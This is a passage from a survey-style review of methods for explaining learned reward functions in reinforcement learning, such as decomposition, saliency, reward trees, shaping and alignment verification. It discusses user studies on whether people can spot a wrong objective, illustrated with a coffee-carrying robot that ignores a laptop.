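Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by when the reward arrives instead of by type. Their agent predicts each of the next N rewards separately and puts everything later into one final term:

Q(s, a) = E[R_t] + γE[R_{t+1}] + … + γ^{N−1}E[R_{t+N−1}] + E[all later discounted rewards]

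Their example is a drone that can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each or up a path to a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the treasure, but these totals don't show when the rewards arrive. The predicted discounted rewards at each step are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for the coins, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for the treasure. They show that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

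To use this on existing agents, Towers and colleagues enlarged the network's output, changed its training objective and retrained agents for three Atari games. The retrained agents scored nearly as well as the originals, but training was slower, with about 10% fewer steps per second. For long tasks, one prediction can cover several steps, which keeps the output short but makes the timing less precise.

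Suppose route A takes the mug four steps, with the laptop underneath on the second and third. Without discounting, the predicted rewards are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Learned weights | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The owner would see the robot's forecast stay flat as the mug crosses the keyboard. This would work even if the robot had no laptop feature, because the forecast needs no named components. The owner still has to notice that a dip is missing, but they know where to look. If the forecast dipped while the mug was near both a laptop and a person, it wouldn't show which one caused the dip. Towers and colleagues suggest combining their method with named components, which would solve this problem.

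They didn't test the forecasts on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) later tested whether people could name a Pac-Man agent's goal from explanations of its decisions.

### Who names the parts?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that reward bars require somebody to split the reward into meaningful terms before the agent starts learning. This is easy in games that award points for different things, but many robot tasks have only one reward, for success. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) got round this in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*. They wrote one reward for shape and another for colour to train a simulated arm that picks up coloured cubes. Their bars compare whole actions, such as picking up one cube or another, because a small movement to the left could serve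 several goals. In one example, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one because the blue cube's advantage on colour outweighed its disadvantage on shape. The arm performed about as well as one trained on the combined reward. Lu and colleagues tested no human participants, and they acknowledge that the method assumes the task contains such sub-rewards.

Software can do some of the work of splitting a reward into components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of a reward function and asks it to return separate, named components. The model can name only what the code contains. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) propose learning the split instead, and note that earlier methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or performed worse. A person would still have to work out what each learned component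 meant.

If the mug robot has a laptop feature with a weight of 0, the chart shows a laptop label with no bar. If the robot has no laptop feature, the label is missing too, and the chart doesn't look incomplete because the remaining bars still add up exactly to the robot's score. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they have in mind and splitting the reward to match. An owner who asked for a laptop bar would then learn that the robot can't draw one.

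## Explaining rewards represented by neural networks

A robot can react to laptops without having a laptop feature. If its reward is a neural network that takes in camera images, the network turns thousands of pixels into one score through layers of arithmetic, and none of its parameters corresponds to anything the mug's owner could name. The robot has no list of feature weights to display, so the owner can't check whether laptops have a weight of 0. Researchers use these networks because the networks can learn a reward even when nobody can write down the right features.

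The owner has reason to examine the network as well as watch the robot. When an agent behaves badly, its behaviour doesn't show whether it has the wrong reward or has failed to maximise the right one, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They also expect goals to be easier to understand than the behaviour that serves them. For example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city knows that the car is going to the airport but can't predict the driver's turns.

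### Scoring each input's influence

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the reward in one situation. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses three versions in a method for repairing rewards. The gradient measures how fast the reward changes when an input changes slightly. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient without its sign. LIME creates many variations on the situation, records the reward for each, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the explanation.

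The gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights, and LIME returns the same weights, but for a neural network both explanations depend on the situation. Suppose the network has learned a penalty of −3 × coffee × closeness to the laptop, where coffee runs from 0 for an empty mug to 1 for a full one. The gradient with respect to closeness is −3 when the mug is full and 0 when it's empty. A careful owner who tested this robot with an empty mug would see the same 0 as on the faulty robot.

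Attribution can also reveal a problem before it happens. In an example from Mahmud and colleagues, a self-driving car has only seen dogs with people walking them. If the attribution for such a scene gives the dogs a low score, the car may not stop for a dog without a person.

Michaud and colleagues applied attribution to neural networks that had learned rewards for simple games. In one game, an agent on an 11×11 grid had to reach a goal square in one of two corners. The network's input was an image from before each move and one from after it. It was trained on the correct rewards, which should be easier than learning from people. Determining whether the agent had reached the goal required the goal's position from the first image and the agent's position from the second, but the gradients were much larger for the second image.

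From the saliency map, the researchers guessed that the network's reward depended only on whether a goal was visible after the move, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. They confirmed this with images they had edited by hand. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they put a goal in both corners, an agent that had just reached one of them got a reward close to 0. The mug's owner could similarly compare the rewards for a photo of the table before and after editing out the laptop.

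### Counterfactual trajectories

Editing images by hand takes time, and an edited image may show something impossible. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a program that generates alternatives the agent could carry out. Each explanation shows part of a trajectory and a different course of action from the same starting state, with the average reward per step for both. A reader can use this to work out which actions raised or lowered the reward.

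The program chooses these pairs using six criteria:

| Criterion | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Validity | a large difference in average reward |
| Proximity | an alternative that resembles the original |
| Diversity | pairs unlike those already shown |
| State importance | a starting state where the policy strongly favours some actions |
| Realisticness | an alternative with a high reward, which a trained agent would be more likely to produce |
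| Sparsity | short trajectories |

The method scales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with adjustable weights. Wehner and colleagues compare two ways of searching for pairs with a high total. Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization tries many sequences of actions from each state of the original trajectory and concentrates on the promising ones. Deviate and Continue makes a few moves that differ from the original and then follows the agent's policy.

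They tested both on an agent that rescues people from a burning building in a grid game. Its reward was a neural network learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations. Instead of human readers, they used a second neural network, which learned from 800 explanations and then predicted the rewards of new trajectories. The researchers converted the explanations into 46 features, such as the average distance to the nearest person. The correlation between the predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60. The Monte Carlo explanations worked best but took about 15 seconds each to generate, compared with 5 seconds for Deviate and Continue. Randomly generated pairs were much less informative than either.

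Validity was most strongly linked to how much the stand-in learned, while sparsity made little difference. Wehner and colleagues warn that people may well need short explanations, because they can't compare dozens of features at once as a network can. The study had no human participants, so the 0.60 shows that the explanations contain usable information about the reward, but not that a person could extract it.

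The emphasis on validity is a problem for the mug's owner. Suppose each unit of path length takes one step. The faulty robot's reward then averages −1 per step on both route A, over the laptop, and route B, the long way round, but −3.5 on route C, past the person. Comparing A with B would help the owner most, because A would average −2.5 with the right weights. But that pair has a validity of 0, and Wehner and colleagues' definition requires the two rewards to differ. The program would favour comparing A with C, which shows only that the robot avoids people.

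### Rewards in the form of trees

Researchers can also avoid having to explain a network by learning the reward in a form people can read. One such form is a reward tree, a series of yes-or-no questions with a fixed reward at the end of each branch. For the mug robot, the first question might be whether the mug is within 20 cm of a person. If it is, the reward is −5. If not, the next question is whether the mug is tilted by more than 10 degrees, and the reward is −4 if it is and −1 if it isn't. This tree has no question about laptops, and the owner would have to notice that omission.

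In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learn such trees from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Their algorithm first estimates an overall score for each trajectory. It then sets the reward at the end of each branch to an average of these scores, weighted towards trajectories that spend longer there. It repeatedly adds the question that most improves the fit, up to a size limit, then prunes questions that don't help enough to justify the extra complexity.

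In one experiment, 62 people compared trajectories from four simulated tasks. Agents trained on the resulting trees did well on two tasks and poorly on the other two. In one of the latter, a car had to drive to a goal. Its tree gave the highest reward for being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most of the successful trajectories went straight ahead, so the algorithm wrongly treated this as part of the task. The researchers found the problem by reading the tree themselves, and didn't ask the participants to read it.

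Trees can represent rewards for fairly complex tasks. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) used reward trees with about 20 leaves to train agents to fly simulated aircraft, and found the trees broadly competitive with neural networks.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, combine the two approaches. Each question in their trees becomes a probability of going left,

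p = σ(β(x·w + b))

where x is the input, w and b are learned, β controls how sharp the decision is, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This allows the tree to learn in the same way as a neural network. Its soft output is the average of the rewards at all the branch ends, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Its hard output is the reward at the likeliest end, which a reader can trace back through a few decisions.

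They tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. A program compared pairs of trajectories using the true reward, which gives 1 point per step as long as the pole is nearly upright and the cart is on the track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The learned tree had three questions, which depended mostly on the pole's angle, and no clear rule about the cart's position. These are the average true scores, out of 200, of agents trained on each reward:

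| Reward used in training | Normal start | Start at the edge of the track |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because nothing seems wrong in the normal setting. The mug robot on a table with no laptop is another example. Kalra and Brown could see the gap in the tree before training any agent, but the neural network's error showed up only when an agent trained on that network started at the edge.

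The trees were harder to use on Atari games, where the input is a stack of video frames. To interpret each question in a tree, Kalra and Brown looked at the frames most and least likely to take the left branch. In the shooting game Beam Rider, their tree gave a high reward when the agent was about to hit an enemy ship but no reward after the hit. The screen flashes yellow both when the agent hits a ship and when it loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to treat the flash as bad. Agents trained on it stayed at one end of the screen and never fired.

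Agents trained with soft outputs generally did better on these games, but soft outputs combine all the branches, so the reward can't be traced to a single path. Bigger trees also lose much of their interpretability. Kalra and Brown found a tree with four levels of questions, trained on images of the digits 0 to 9, hard to interpret.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can write the reward as a computer program. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues give a model expert demonstrations and ask for Python functions that score the demonstrated states higher than states from random behaviour. They test each function, show the model the states that the function scored wrongly, ask for a corrected version and keep the best functions. They can also train an agent on the best function so far and use the agent's trajectories as further examples of what not to reward.

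On 20 grid-world tasks, agents trained on these rewards did at least as well as agents trained with GAIL, an established neural-network method. The language model had eight demonstrations per task, while GAIL had 2,000. Sapora and colleagues describe the rewards as inherently interpretable. They measured how often the language model reused functions it had already written, but they report no test of whether people could read the rewards and predict an agent's behaviour.

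Two of the published programs suggest how much readability can vary. The reward for setting a timer on a phone is over 200 lines long, but a programmer could follow it. According to one comment, entering the right digits counts as success even if the timer hasn't started, and a user who wanted it to start would object. The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, refers to its inputs only by number. According to the comments, negative values of the first two inputs earn a "strong bonus". But a value of −1 for either one lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while a value of +1 lowers it by 2. Someone who trusted the comments would misunderstand the reward, and the owner of a mug robot probably couldn't check the code.

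Some of the errors Sapora and colleagues describe are omissions, which are easy to miss even in clear code. For example, when a task required the agent to open two doors in order, the generated reward often ignored the order.

Research on chatbot reward models, which score written answers, offers other ways to explain a network. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns several component rewards and gives GPT-4 the answers that score highest and lowest on each. GPT-4 labels the components, for example "Informal vs. Formal", and its labels closely resemble the attributes used to generate the data. The mug robot could similarly sort photos of its table by reward and show its owner the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

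Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, supplemented the text with readable inputs, such as the answer's length and a toxicity score. They then applied LIME and a related method, SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. They found that the models relied more on context and supportive framing than on isolated keywords. A robot's network could receive measured distances along with the camera image, although its output might still depend on the laptop's pixels.

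### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a perfectly accurate picture of a reward can mislead people, because rescaling and potential shaping change the numbers but not the best policy. Suppose the faulty mug robot's reward includes a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = −3 whenever the mug is over a laptop and 0 everywhere else. On route A, the mug is over the laptop on the second and third of four steps. Without discounting, the rewards are:

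| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 | −10 |
| Learned weights | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Learned weights with shaping | −1 | −4 | −1 | +2 | −4 |

The shaped reward subtracts 3 points when the mug moves over the laptop and adds them back when it leaves. Route A still totals −4 and route B −6, so the robot still carries the coffee over the laptop. But if the owner edited the laptop out of the image at step 2, the reward for that step would rise from −4 to −1, which would suggest that the reward function discourages carrying coffee over the laptop. A counterfactual explanation that covered only the first two steps would give the same impression, with an average reward of −2.5 for route A and −1 for route B.

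A learned reward can easily include shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that people tend to reward progress towards a goal as well as reaching it, so their feedback may already be shaped.

Michaud and colleagues found that large errors in a reward can have little effect on behaviour. When they placed goals in both corners of the grid, their network's rewards were far from the correct ones, yet agents trained on them did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, a saliency map showed that the network relied mostly on the score display at the edge of the screen. Without the display, the network's rewards became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746 respectively.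 The saliency map correctly identified what the network depended on, but it was a poor guide to how much removing it would affect the agent's behaviour.

Conversely, a tiny change to a reward can matter a lot if it swaps the best option with the second best. The EPIC distance compares two rewards while ignoring shaping and scale. Using it to judge a learned reward requires the correct reward, though, and people usually have a robot learn a reward because nobody can write the correct one down.

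Jenner and Gleave solve this problem by simplifying the reward before showing it to anyone. A program searches for the shaping that makes the reward as simple as possible, measured by either the average size of the rewards or the average change from one step to the next. The shaped rewards in the table have an average size of 2 and change by 3 points at every step. Without shaping, the rewards have an average size of 1 and don't change, so the version that shows the robot's indifference to laptops is simpler by both measures.

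On a 10×10 grid, Jenner and Gleave's simplification method recovered something close to the original reward from versions they had deliberately obscured with shaping. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons remained noisy and hard to read. The researchers conclude that the learning algorithms had probably picked up something other than the true reward, since shaping alone couldn't account for the noise. They judged the results from plots and didn't test whether other people found the simplified rewards easier to understand.

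### When the policy doesn't follow the reward

Even someone who understands a reward perfectly may not be able to predict an agent that learned its policy by trial and error. The car in Bewley and Lecue's experiment got its highest reward for reaching the goal, so a person reading the top of its reward tree would expect it to go there. The tree described the reward correctly, but in the training run that the researchers examined, the agent quickly learned to avoid the penalties and then mostly settled for moderate rewards elsewhere. Its visits to the goal became more frequent until around episode 700 of 1,000, then declined.

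Simplifying a reward can widen this gap, because shaping can make the best policy easier or harder to find. Jenner and Gleave therefore acknowledge that an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version, even though the two rewards are equivalent in theory. The simplified reward that the owner sees might have trained the robot to behave differently.

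The gap is narrower if the agent plans with its reward every time it acts, as the mug robot does. In Bewley and colleagues' aircraft tasks, the agent uses a learned model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores them with the reward tree, takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again. If the mug robot had a separately trained policy instead, its owner would need to study its reward and also watch it work, ideally with water in the mug and a laptop on the table.

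## Whether explanations let people detect a wrong objective

To detect an error in a robot's reward, people have to understand the reward and compare it with what they want. The mug robot's owner might read its display, watch some clips and correctly conclude that the robot gives laptops no weight, yet still see nothing wrong. "Laptop: 0" can look like a sensible setting for a robot that carries coffee, and the owner may not notice the problem until the robot holds a mug over the keyboard.

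The owner can also detect the error without understanding the reward. If they see the mug pass over the laptop, they may wrongly conclude that the robot is drawn to laptops, with a weight of +2, but they will still stop the robot.

Detection is also harder to score than understanding, because the score depends on how common errors are. If a fifth of the robots have wrong objectives, an owner who approves every robot without looking is right 80% of the time, and one who rejects every robot catches all the wrong objectives. Results are therefore much more informative when researchers report people's accuracy on good and bad objectives separately.

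### Naming an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tested whether people could tell what a game-playing agent was trying to do. The researchers trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
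| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They recruited 100 people online, showed them explanations of the agents' decisions at particular moments in the game, and asked them to pick the agent's goal from these four. Guessing at random would give 25% accuracy. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence describing its next action, and a saliency map.

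| Explanation | Accuracy | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Accuracy of those answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing for all four goals only with the videos. With the videos, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine or fewer with each of the other explanations.

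The agent trying to lose a life comes closest in this study to having a wrong objective, since hardly anyone would want that. With the videos, participants gave 45 correct answers out of 100 about this agent, but in another 49 they said it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. With the forecasts, accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.5%, because this was the only goal with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy with the forecasts was close to chance. The sign of the reward wouldn't help the mug robot's owner, because every route has a negative score under both the right weights and the wrong ones.

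Descriptions of the next action worked best for the agent that was trying to survive, with 46.5% of answers correct. But people who saw these descriptions chose "survive" in 36% of their answers across all agents, so some of the correct answers probably came from a habit of assuming that agents want to stay alive. The researchers also suspect such a bias, although they say it needs more research. It would seriously hinder detection, because people would tend to assume that a faulty agent had a sensible goal.

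With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When they were very confident about an answer based on the next action, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the next-action descriptions almost as easy to understand as the videos, but were right about half as often when using them. Self-rated understanding did not correlate with accuracy for any of the explanations. An owner who feels they understand the robot may well stop checking it.

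The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show how much any of the explanations helped. Comparing scores with the 25% expected from random guessing doesn't fully solve this, because people who favour certain answers can beat 25% on some goals without learning anything. Participants also chose from a list of goals, which made the task easier than it would be at home, where an owner would have to think of "ignores laptops" without a list. They were asked to name the goal but not to judge it. The researchers add that some people found the explanations confusing and that the agents sometimes played badly, so clearer instructions and better agents might raise the scores.

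### Judging whether an update helped

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants knew exactly what the agent was supposed to do. It moved around a grid, and the researchers explained the scoring: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected any actions they disagreed with. The system then proposed a replacement from a small bank of agents, each trained with different weights, choosing the one whose actions best matched the corrections so far. An update could therefore bring in an agent with a worse reward.

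Solomon and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the change, each with a separate group. One group read a notice that the agent had changed, and the system adopted the update automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and decided which to keep. One of these groups saw the board on which they had just given feedback, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most, which the researchers call salient contrast. They analysed results from 280 people and counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent had the better average score over 18 boards.

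People in the salient-contrast group made the most correct choices. The difference was largest for harmful updates, where they were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again (p = 0.0002). The significance tests appear to treat each person's five decisions as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that p-value suggests, but the gap is large.

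The people who saw the same board accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people's default belief that their feedback has helped, and connect it to earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

That may be only part of the explanation. In the group with automatic updates, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the feedback board, the one people had been working on, but only 65% improved its average over all 18 boards. So at least a quarter of the updates that didn't improve the average did improve the score on the feedback board. If the other groups' updates were similar, some of the people who accepted a harmful update had read the demonstration correctly but were misled by an unrepresentative board. When the researchers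 scored choices by the feedback board alone, the people who saw that board did best.

People's ratings didn't reflect which format gave them better agents. Overall satisfaction was about the same in the three groups that saw demonstrations, and people who saw the same board gave higher ratings for how well the explanation showed the effect of their feedback. But the salient-contrast group had better agents, averaging 9.77, compared with 8.11 for automatic updates. At the end, everyone chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let their agent play. The salient-contrast group was the only one in which people who let their agent play had better agents than those who played themselves.

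The mug robot could not easily use this method, because the researchers used the correct scoring rule to find the most revealing board. If an update made the robot ignore laptops, it would rank the laptop scene too low when using its new weights, as it would when choosing clips for a policy summary.

Solomon and colleagues cite work by Amitai and Amir on finding situations where two policies disagree, which a program can do without knowing the correct reward. This would find the laptop scene if the old robot avoided laptops, but it wouldn't help the owner of a robot that has always ignored them.

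### Checking rules that are written out in full

Engineers can also state what a robot must do as a formal specification, a set of precise rules about its behaviour. Unlike a reward, which scores all behaviour, a specification only separates allowed from forbidden behaviour. To check either a specification or a list of weights, a person must work out from the written objective whether it could lead to something they don't want.

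One language for such rules is signal temporal logic (STL). A specification for the mug robot might be:

G[0,20](distance to person > 0.2) ∧ F[0,20](mug on table)

G means a condition holds throughout the interval, and F means it holds at some point during the interval. So the mug must stay more than 20 cm from the person for all 20 seconds and be on the table at some point. Both rules are reasonable, but together they still allow the robot to carry the mug over the laptop.

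*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people could find such gaps. It gave 62 people specifications for a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. Each person judged 30 cases, shown as formulas, English text or decision trees.

On average, they got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

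Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were usually right when the specification was valid and usually wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. The mug robot's owner would be doing the same if they read the weights, pictured the mug going neatly around the table and approved the robot.

People preferred the rules presented in English, but this did not significantly change their accuracy. Those who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 people with the most experience were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable and found that none had tested this on people.

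*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tried to make people think harder about each specification. Its 55 participants now only had to answer "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two of the three groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They drew three winning paths that obeyed the rules to call a specification valid, or one losing path that obeyed the rules to call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rules.

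People who drew paths with this feedback got 67% right, those who drew without feedback got 66%, and the control group, who didn't have to draw, got 62%. These differences were not significant, and both drawing groups took about twice as long as the control group. This time, whether a specification was valid did not predict whether people judged it correctly, so the bias towards approval did not clearly reappear.

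Drawing examples may not have helped because a correct example can support a wrong conclusion. For invalid specifications, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. Drawing three winning paths that obey the rules doesn't show that every path that obeys them wins. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules allowed it. In the mug example, this would mean asking what the robot could do to upset its owner without lowering its score. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by showing people edge cases, such as paths that only just satisfy the rules.

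### Testing the robot instead

*Value Alignment Verification* proposes testing whether a robot is aligned with a human using as few questions as possible. The test is like a driving test, which lets an examiner find out whether someone drives safely without understanding how they think. A robot counts as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward, so doubling all the reward weights doesn't change whether it is aligned.

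If the reward is linear, a program can turn the human's preferences into a set of inequalities. Take any decision where the human considers action a the best available and action b worse. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the expected discounted feature totals if the robot takes each action and then follows the human's best policy. The human's weights w must satisfy

w·(Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The program writes one such inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse alternative in each state, and stacks the feature differences as the rows of a matrix Δ. A robot with weights w′ passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive.

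The paper proves that a robot that passes is aligned, provided it always acts to maximise its reward. A robot that fails may still be aligned, for example if two options are equally good for the human and the robot's reward function favours only one of them. The inequality is strict because a robot with all its weights at 0 would rate every choice equally and could do anything.

For the mug, treating each route as a single action gives:

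| Comparison | Difference in tilt, laptop, person, path length | Result with the owner's weights | Result with the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 0, −2, 0, +2 | +4 | −2 |
| B minus C | 0, 0, −2, +2 | +8 | +8 |

The robot fails the first comparison because it prefers A, while a robot with the right weights would prefer B. The tester can find this out without seeing the robot's weights by asking whether it prefers A or B, which checks the same inequality.

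Many of the inequalities are usually redundant, and the program can remove them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to reach a green square on an island without going into the water, and two questions are enough. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the green square to walking further, and the other checks that it prefers walking on land to walking in water.

A pass applies only to the environment that the test was built for. A mug robot with a laptop weight of −1.5 passes both comparisons in the table but goes over the laptop if someone moves a chair and makes route B longer. The paper proves that two queries can verify a robot across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, which isn't possible in a kitchen.

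The method also assumes that the tester knows the human's weights, but the mug's owner has never written theirs down. To remove this assumption, the researchers let people choose between pairs of trajectories. A program estimates the reward from these choices and keeps the most useful pairs as the test. The researchers tried this on a simulated self-driving car, with another program standing in for the human. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them used only six of the original 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real human preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

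Preference questions also work on a robot that has no laptop feature, because it can still choose between A and B, and would still choose A. But the guarantee depends on the robot pursuing the reward it reports. The game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin had been trained with a correct reward, so it could pass a test of that reward. Watching an agent's actions avoids this problem but loses the guarantee, because an agent that takes a good action once may act differently the next time.

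### Scoring a reward against a ranking

Value alignment verification gives a pass or a fail. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives a score between −1 and 1 for how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of behaviours:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The owner ranks the mug's routes B, A, C, and the faulty robot ranks them A, B, C. The two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

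An example from the paper shows how the score can help detect a badly chosen return value. A car gets a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that ends safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the disagreement on one pair gives a score of about 0.67.

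Using the coefficient doesn't require knowing the correct reward. Rescaling the reward or adding potential shaping provably leaves the coefficient unchanged, as long as the behaviours in each pair have the same starting conditions.

But like feature ranking, the score weights all pairs equally, so it could hide the mug robot's mistake. If the owner ranked 12 routes and disagreed with the robot only about A and B, the score would still be high, at (65 − 1)/66, or 0.97, even though that pair determines whether the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

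The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning, using a small grid game in which an agent needs to eat but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, which they could also watch as clips.

| What participants saw besides the clips and ranking | Better reward chosen | Workload, out of 7 |
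|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The first row is the most relevant to reward explanations. These participants could see the complete reward function, knew what the expert wanted and had relevant training, yet 55% did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the result. However, three participants got everything right without the coefficient.

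The improvement in the other two rows is less surprising given that the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success. People could therefore tell fairly directly from the coefficient which reward was better. In a home, somebody would have to produce the ranking, and the researchers didn't count the time that would take.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used real human judgments and a harder task. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a moon-landing game, and chose the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted eight reward weights to match the choices. All eleven could see how their current weights scored both clips in each pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

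Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants' rewards (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). The groups were tiny and the results within each varied widely, so the true difference could be much smaller. People with the coefficient also reported a lower workload, though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, against 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the weights directly from the 148 choices. The resulting agents landed on the target 70% of the time, about as well as those from the group with the coefficient. Once somebody has made enough comparisons, having a person tune the weights may not be worthwhile.

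### Remembering a preference or recognising one

To check a display of weights, the mug's owner has to decide how much laptops should matter relative to spills and detours, and few people could answer that with a number. In a preference test, the owner says whether they would rather have the mug go over the laptop or around it. They can answer without knowing anything about rewards or predicting what the robot will do.

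Tests take more work than explanations at the start. In the driving simulation, accuracy kept improving noticeably up to about 50 comparisons, which would take the owner more than eight minutes at ten seconds each. But the owner can reuse the test on a replacement robot or after a software update, whereas they would have to read and judge a new explanation each time.

People can also make mistakes on a test. If they overlook the laptop while comparing routes, the program will build that oversight into the test. Prompts about which features to focus on, like those Merker and colleagues added to their preference questions, might make the answers more reliable.

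If the robot has a laptop feature with a weight of zero, a full list of weights, unlike a test, shows this even if nobody thought to check for laptops.

A designer could therefore use the list to write the test. For every feature with a weight of 0, the robot would show the owner two routes, one that passes over the object and a slightly longer one that avoids it. The owner would choose the shorter route when the object is a fork, which matches the robot's choice, but the longer route when it is a laptop, which would show that the robot's weight of 0 for the laptop is wrong.

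## Using explanations to correct the learned reward

Suppose the mug robot's owner reads "laptop: 0" and sees that it's wrong. They still need to correct that weight, preferably without changing the other three, which are right. They could type in a new number, but few people would know whether it should be −3 or −30, and a neural-network reward has no such number to edit. Researchers have instead used explanations to collect feedback that people may find easier to give. The robot can ask the owner to judge its explanation, or it can tell them what to demonstrate next.

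### Judging the robot's reasons

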